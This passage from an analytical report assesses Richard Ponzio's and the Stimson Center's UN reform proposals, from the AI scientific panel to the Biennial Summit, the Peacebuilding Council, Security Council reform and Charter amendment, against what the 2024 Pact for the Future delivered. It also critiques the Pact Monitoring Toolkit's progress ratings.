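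The Panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and do not represent governments or employers. Governments launched the Dialogue on 25 September 2025, and Guterres invited applications for the Panel, according to IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance*. The General Assembly voted in February 2026 to appoint the 40 people he had recommended. Ponzio's forecast of 12 months was right about the resolution but too optimistic about a working panel.

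In their June 2026 report, Ponzio and colleagues rated the appointments "Minimal Progress" and listed them under "Regulatory bodies established by UN", although the Panel only assesses evidence and cannot regulate anyone. Their calendar had the Panel's report and a meeting of the Dialogue due in Geneva in July 2026, and another Dialogue meeting in New York in May 2027. The rating therefore reflects the Panel's creation, since it was too early to judge whether its advice was useful.

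The same report's many recommendations for Action 30, on technology and human rights, do not include the agency. The IA2 is also missing from the list of abbreviations, where it had appeared in 2023 and 2024. The report is mainly about carrying out what governments have already agreed, so these omissions do not prove that Ponzio has given up on the agency. He and his co-authors still thought that voluntary guidelines and fragmented regulation had "fallen short".

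Their main remedy was for governments to require human-rights impact assessments for AI and other new technologies. They also wanted assessment mechanisms built into the Compact's review, with the Panel and the Dialogue as partners. They called for universal rules and closer alignment of national standards in the longer term. Governments could use such assessments to do some of the checking once planned for the IA2, but each would decide for itself whether to require them of its own companies.

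## The UN reforms he proposed and what the Pact delivered

Among Ponzio's proposals outside technology, the Biennial Summit has been held once, in a much weaker form than he wanted. The UN's peacebuilding body is still advisory, and governments are still arguing over how to enlarge the Security Council.

### The Biennial Summit

In 2015 the Albright-Gambari Commission, which Ponzio directed, proposed turning the G20 into a "G20+". As Durch and colleagues describe it, a modest secretariat would connect the G20 with the UN, regional bodies and the main global institutions for finance, trade and labor. Together they would address issues such as tax cooperation and government debt. The Commission hoped this would help prevent another crash like that of 2008–2009.

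The Commission took much of this from one of its members, the economist José Antonio Ocampo. He and Joseph Stiglitz had earlier called for a Global Economic Coordination Council, in which groups of countries would cast votes weighted by economic size, roughly as they do at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The council would look for problems that no single institution covers, such as the environmental effects of trade policy.

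Guterres's 2021 version was a meeting of leaders without weighted votes. In its submission for the Pact's zero draft, the Stimson Center opened the meeting to all 193 UN members and gave it three functions:

- work out policies with governments and outside groups that join up economic, social and environmental problems
- offer political support and other incentives to countries that attempt difficult economic reforms
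- spot economic threats and take "concrete actions" in a crisis

Between summits, a small secretariat with staff from the financial institutions, the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the G20 presidency would hold leaders to their decisions. Stimson also hoped the summit would bring powerful leaders back to the General Assembly's annual high-level week, where their attendance had declined.

Negotiators kept the meeting but dropped the functions and the secretariat. In Revision 3, the meeting's purpose was to "establish more systematic links and coordination" between the UN and the financial institutions. In a commentary that month, the Stimson Center (2024) acknowledged that this gave "limited guidance" but said governments welcomed the idea. Action 48, as adopted, was weaker still. It included no decision to hold the summit, so no leader had promised to attend.

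The first summit took place in New York on 24 September 2025. According to the United Nations' concept note, *First Biennial Summit for a sustainable, inclusive and resilient global economy* (2025), organizers invited leaders from every member state. They narrowed the subject to financing the Sustainable Development Goals and planned to end with a summary by Guterres rather than an agreement negotiated by governments.

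| Version | Participants | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Ocampo and Stiglitz | Groups of countries with weighted votes | Coordinate economic policy across institutions |
| Commission's G20+, 2015 | G20, UN, financial, trade, labor and regional bodies | Cooperate on tax, debt and similar issues, with a secretariat |
| Guterres, 2021 | Leaders of the G20 and of the UN's Economic and Social Council, and heads of financial institutions | Work toward a more stable and inclusive world economy |
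| Stimson submission, 2023 | All UN members, G20 leaders, and heads of financial institutions and the WTO | Three functions, with a secretariat |
| First summit, 2025 | All UN members invited, with heads of financial institutions and the WTO | Review existing promises on development finance |

IISD's *UN Convenes First Biennial Development Finance Summit* (2025) reports that IMF head Kristalina Georgieva told countries to "get your house in the best possible order" and control their debts. South African president Cyril Ramaphosa, who held the G20 presidency, called for faster and fairer debt relief and changes to global tax rules. Stimson had wanted a summit where leaders could settle such priorities, but this one gave them no way to do so.

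In *Secretary-General's remarks to the First Biennial Summit*, Guterres called the meeting "the first of its kind" and "a powerful display of political capital". In its press release, the United Nations (2025) said the summit acted on a "key commitment" in the Pact, although governments had only noted the initiative.

Before the summit met, Durch and colleagues wrote that it was "poised to drive" all six of the Pact's Actions on international finance. There is little sign of that so far. The main difficulty is that the UN cannot order the IMF or the World Bank to change. According to *The UN Pact for the Future*, an assessment by the Egmont Institute, a Brussels think tank, governments acknowledged in the Pact that the institutions' own governing bodies must lead reform, and countries with large voting shares can resist it there.

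Ponzio and colleagues report that the World Bank's 2025 review of its shareholding left voting power unchanged. Their June 2026 list of the forums driving financial reform does not include the Biennial Summit. The next summit would fall in 2027 on a two-year schedule, under a new Secretary-General who may not share Guterres's interest in it.

### The Peacebuilding Council

Stimson wanted to turn the Peacebuilding Commission into a stronger council, as governments had done with the UN's human rights commission. The new body would lead efforts to prevent conflict in places the Security Council was not directly dealing with. It could replace the Trusteeship Council, a main UN organ that has had no territories to supervise since 1994, though Stimson did not insist on this.

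Its most distinctive tool would be the "peacebuilding audit", an idea Durch and colleagues credit to the researchers Cedric de Coning and Necla Tschirgi. The audit would regularly review every country for early warning signs of conflict, much as the UN now reviews every country's human rights record. Including every country would avoid singling out fragile states, but it would also require powerful governments to accept scrutiny of their own stability.

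Governments adopted neither the council nor the audits. In Action 44 they promised to make "greater use" of the Commission and to strengthen its "advisory, bridging and convening role", but only "in line with the mandate of the Commission", so it gained no new powers. The Stimson Center had complained that the equivalent Action in Revision 3 contained no "imaginative or consequential ideas".

The next opportunity was the UN's 2025 review of its peacebuilding work. Durch and colleagues were "less sanguine" that it would lead to ambitious changes, because of tensions between major powers and because the Security Council's permanent members guard their privileges. They did see one way forward if Security Council reform stays stalled, because countries that want a bigger role there may focus on peacebuilding instead.

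Their caution was justified. The General Assembly and the Security Council ended the review with matching resolutions that created an annual Peacebuilding Week and brought UN country staff and financial institutions into the Commission's discussions of individual countries. The Commission remains an advisory body. Ponzio and colleagues add that it sent the Economic and Social Council three advisory documents in 2024 and none in 2025.

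The UN's Peacebuilding Fund is also short of money. It received $132.3 million in voluntary contributions in 2025, about half its target. Since January 2025, the General Assembly has added $50 million a year from members' compulsory dues. Ponzio and colleagues link this addition to the Pact, but the Assembly approved it before it adopted the Pact. Their 2026 recommendations on peace and security do not include the Peacebuilding Council.

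### Security Council reform

The Security Council has five permanent members with a veto (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten members elected for two-year terms. Stimson proposed adding six elected seats and letting elected members run for immediate re-election, which the Charter forbids. This would have made the Council more representative without reopening the two hardest questions, which are who deserves a permanent seat and what to do about the veto.

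In Actions 39 to 41, governments agreed to enlarge the Security Council, to correct the historical injustice to Africa and to "intensify efforts" to agree on the future of the veto. They left the number of seats and the types of membership to negotiations under way since 2008. Guterres called the result the strongest language on Council reform in a generation. The Egmont Institute also welcomed it as an unexpected outcome, but warned that agreeing on principles did not mean every government wholeheartedly supported reform.

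The talks have moved slowly since. In late 2024 delegations held their first sessions devoted to limiting the veto, and by April 2026 they had six formal models for a new Council. They are meant to combine these into one "consolidated model" as a basis for negotiation. One camp, including the Nordic countries and the G4 (Brazil, Germany, India and Japan), wants to start bargaining over a text. Another, including the African and Arab groups, wants agreement on the main principles first. Ponzio and colleagues did not expect a consolidated model in 2026.

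Meanwhile, permanent members are using the veto more often. Ponzio and colleagues count an average of 1.4 vetoes a year from 1990 to 2015 and 5.2 a year from 2016 to 2025. They now propose a larger Security Council than they did before, with up to 25 members and more permanent as well as elected seats. This is closer to what many governments want, but it revives the dispute over permanent seats that Stimson's earlier plan had avoided.

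### The environment, civilian experts and emergency platforms

Stimson's proposed Earth Stewardship Council would have reviewed how well each country protected shared resources for future generations, but governments did not take it up. Ponzio wrote that negotiators had further weakened Actions 9 and 10, on climate and the environment, in the final weeks, and he regretted that the environment had no chapter of its own. In Action 10, governments did aim to finish a treaty on plastic pollution by the end of 2024, but they missed that date. Talks in Geneva failed in August 2025 after oil and gas producers blocked limits on making new plastic.

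The plan for 500 civilian experts and 50 senior mediators also included a reserve of up to 2,000 trained UN staff. In 2026 Ponzio and colleagues proposed a similar body, the Civilian Protection Support Mechanism, with 2,400 additional personnel to protect civilians when peacekeepers leave. They argue that civilian teams cost far less than troops, but the UN's 2026 budget cut about 2,900 posts, so it is a difficult time to ask for new staff.

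Guterres proposed emergency platforms, and the Stimson Center supported the idea. In a major shock such as a pandemic or financial crash, the UN would bring together governments, agencies and companies under rules agreed beforehand. In Revision 3, governments would have asked for detailed protocols, including rules for when to start and end each platform. Stimson insisted that the platforms were a "force multiplier" and not a "power grab", which suggests that some governments feared the UN would gain too much authority.

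The term no longer appeared in the final version. Ponzio called this a setback but thought governments still backed the proposal's "key elements". That seems generous, since under Action 54 the Secretary-General is only to "consider approaches" to strengthening the UN's response "within existing authorities", rather than draw up rules for using a new tool.

### Ponzio's verdict

Just Security published Ponzio's assessment soon after the summit under a headline that called the Pact a "milestone". He described the agreements as "hard-fought" and "imperfect", and as "stepping stones" to more ambitious reforms. His two examples of promising innovation were the Biennial Summit and the new AI bodies. He criticized the losses on the environment, emergency platforms and technology transfer, as well as the lack of timelines and progress indicators for most Actions. He also wanted governments to go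 well beyond the single review planned for 2028.

He did not list the Peacebuilding Council among his disappointments, although it had been one of his main requests. He may still have hoped for progress on it in the 2025 review, which he named as an opportunity to carry the Pact forward.

His article with William Durch and Joris Larik, published in summer 2025, was less enthusiastic. By then Donald Trump had returned to the US presidency and begun withdrawing the US from several UN bodies. The three still considered the Pact's adoption a success, but they thought it unlikely that governments would carry out all of it. They warned that the UN could end up like the Holy Roman Empire, which survived for decades after it had stopped mattering. They cited the planned Biennial Summit as evidence that reform "can and does still happen".

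### "Pact Plus" and the UN Charter

Ponzio called a set of improvements to the Pact and its annexes "Pact Plus." He drew on a speech by Brazilian president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who told the General Assembly the day after the summit that "one-off adjustments are not enough" and called for a comprehensive revision of the Charter. Guterres's High-Level Advisory Board had recommended Charter revision in 2023, but only for the Security Council. Ponzio wanted governments to consider whether other parts of the Pact needed amendments too.

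His target for structural changes to the Charter was September 2028, when leaders are due to review the Pact. He hoped they would introduce the changes then, or at least begin negotiating them. A new Secretary-General takes office in January 2027, which would leave about 20 months to build support.

The obstacle is the Charter's amendment rule. Under Article 109, two-thirds of the General Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council can call a conference to review the Charter, and no permanent member can veto that decision. But an amendment takes effect only after two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members, have ratified it, so any one of the five could block a reform that weakened the veto.

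This makes an amendment by 2028 unlikely, though governments have amended the Charter before, enlarging the Council from 11 to 15 members in the 1960s. Ponzio and colleagues seem to accept this in their 2026 report, where they call changes in procedure "a more promising avenue" for now. They suggest, for example, that the General Assembly recommend penalties, such as suspension from a UN body, for countries that use force illegally. But their proposed 25-member Security Council would still need a Charter amendment.

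### The critics and Ponzio's answer

The harshest early criticism came in the Center for Global Development's *The UN Pact for the Future* (2024), a blog post published three days after the Pact's adoption. The center, a Washington think tank, takes no institutional positions. The post predicted that the Pact would "quickly become a relic of the past" and identified "two fatal flaws": its vision was out of touch with current events, and governments could not deliver what they had pledged. One example was the renewed promise that rich countries would spend 0.7 percent of national income on aid, a target from 1970 that hardly any had met.

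Later aid figures support the second criticism. Ponzio and colleagues report that aid from major donors fell by 23.1 percent between 2024 and 2025, and that only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden met the target.

The Egmont Institute was milder, calling the Pact a "modest boost" for reform. It saw the text as the "lowest common denominator" that governments could accept, and largely blamed the countries that benefit from the current system, since reform needs their consent. That explanation fits the record on the Security Council and the IMF better than the idea that negotiators simply lacked ambition.

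Ponzio had already defended the summit on Just Security's podcast against the charge that it produced mostly process. He and his co-authors responded more fully in their 2026 report, arguing that the Pact proves governments can still reach broad agreement, that work on it is producing "tangible" results, and that the Actions they track do not depend on a bigger bureaucracy or much more money. The first point does little to answer the Center for Global Development, which had more doubts about whether governments would carry out the Pact than about whether they could agree. The claim about results matters more, and it rests partly on monitoring by Ponzio and his co-authors.

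### Measuring progress since 2024

Stimson and the New School, a university in New York, developed the Pact Monitoring Toolkit because governments had agreed no overall system for tracking the Pact. For each commitment they cover, researchers choose one or more indicators, set a target, and compare the latest data with a baseline from around September 2024. They covered 24 Actions in 2025 and 40 in 2026, and plan to reach all 56 in 2027. Ponzio and colleagues published these results in June 2026:

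| Rating | Definition | Indicators | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantive progress | At least 5% toward the target | 132 | 29% |
| Minimal progress | Some movement, but less than 5% | 120 | 27% |
| No progress | No significant change | 136 | 30% |
| Regression | At least 5% in the wrong direction | 64 | 14% |

More than half of the 452 indicators show some progress, but fewer than a third show substantive progress, and 200 show none or have gone backward. The results are worst in the areas most important to Ponzio's UN reforms. In the chapter on peace and security, 20 percent of indicators have gone backward, as have 17 percent in the chapter on global governance, compared with almost 7 percent in the chapter on science and technology.

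Advocates of the Pact assigned the ratings, and some are hard to defend. They recorded "minimal progress" on General Assembly proposals to curb the veto, although the Assembly had adopted no new ones. They gave the same rating to the number of countries the Peacebuilding Commission worked with, which went from ten countries and regions in 2023 to seven countries in 2025.

Another indicator counts how often the General Assembly has met to discuss a veto. The total rose from 17 to 18, which was enough for a rating of "substantive progress". But the Assembly has to hold a debate whenever a permanent member casts a veto, so the score can improve because the Security Council is blocked more often.

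At least one questionable rating counts against the Pact. The share of women using the internet rose from 65 to 71 percent, an increase well above the 5 percent threshold, but its rating was "minimal progress." Stimson has put the full set of indicators online, so other researchers can check and challenge the ratings.

A bigger limitation is that many indicators track world trends that would have changed even without the Pact, such as internet access, food prices and developing countries' debt. The toolkit also weights all indicators equally, so a small rise in membership of the Outer Space Treaty counts as much as a deadlock over the Security Council. The toolkit is useful for finding where governments are falling behind, but its overall percentages are weak evidence of how much change the Pact itself has caused.
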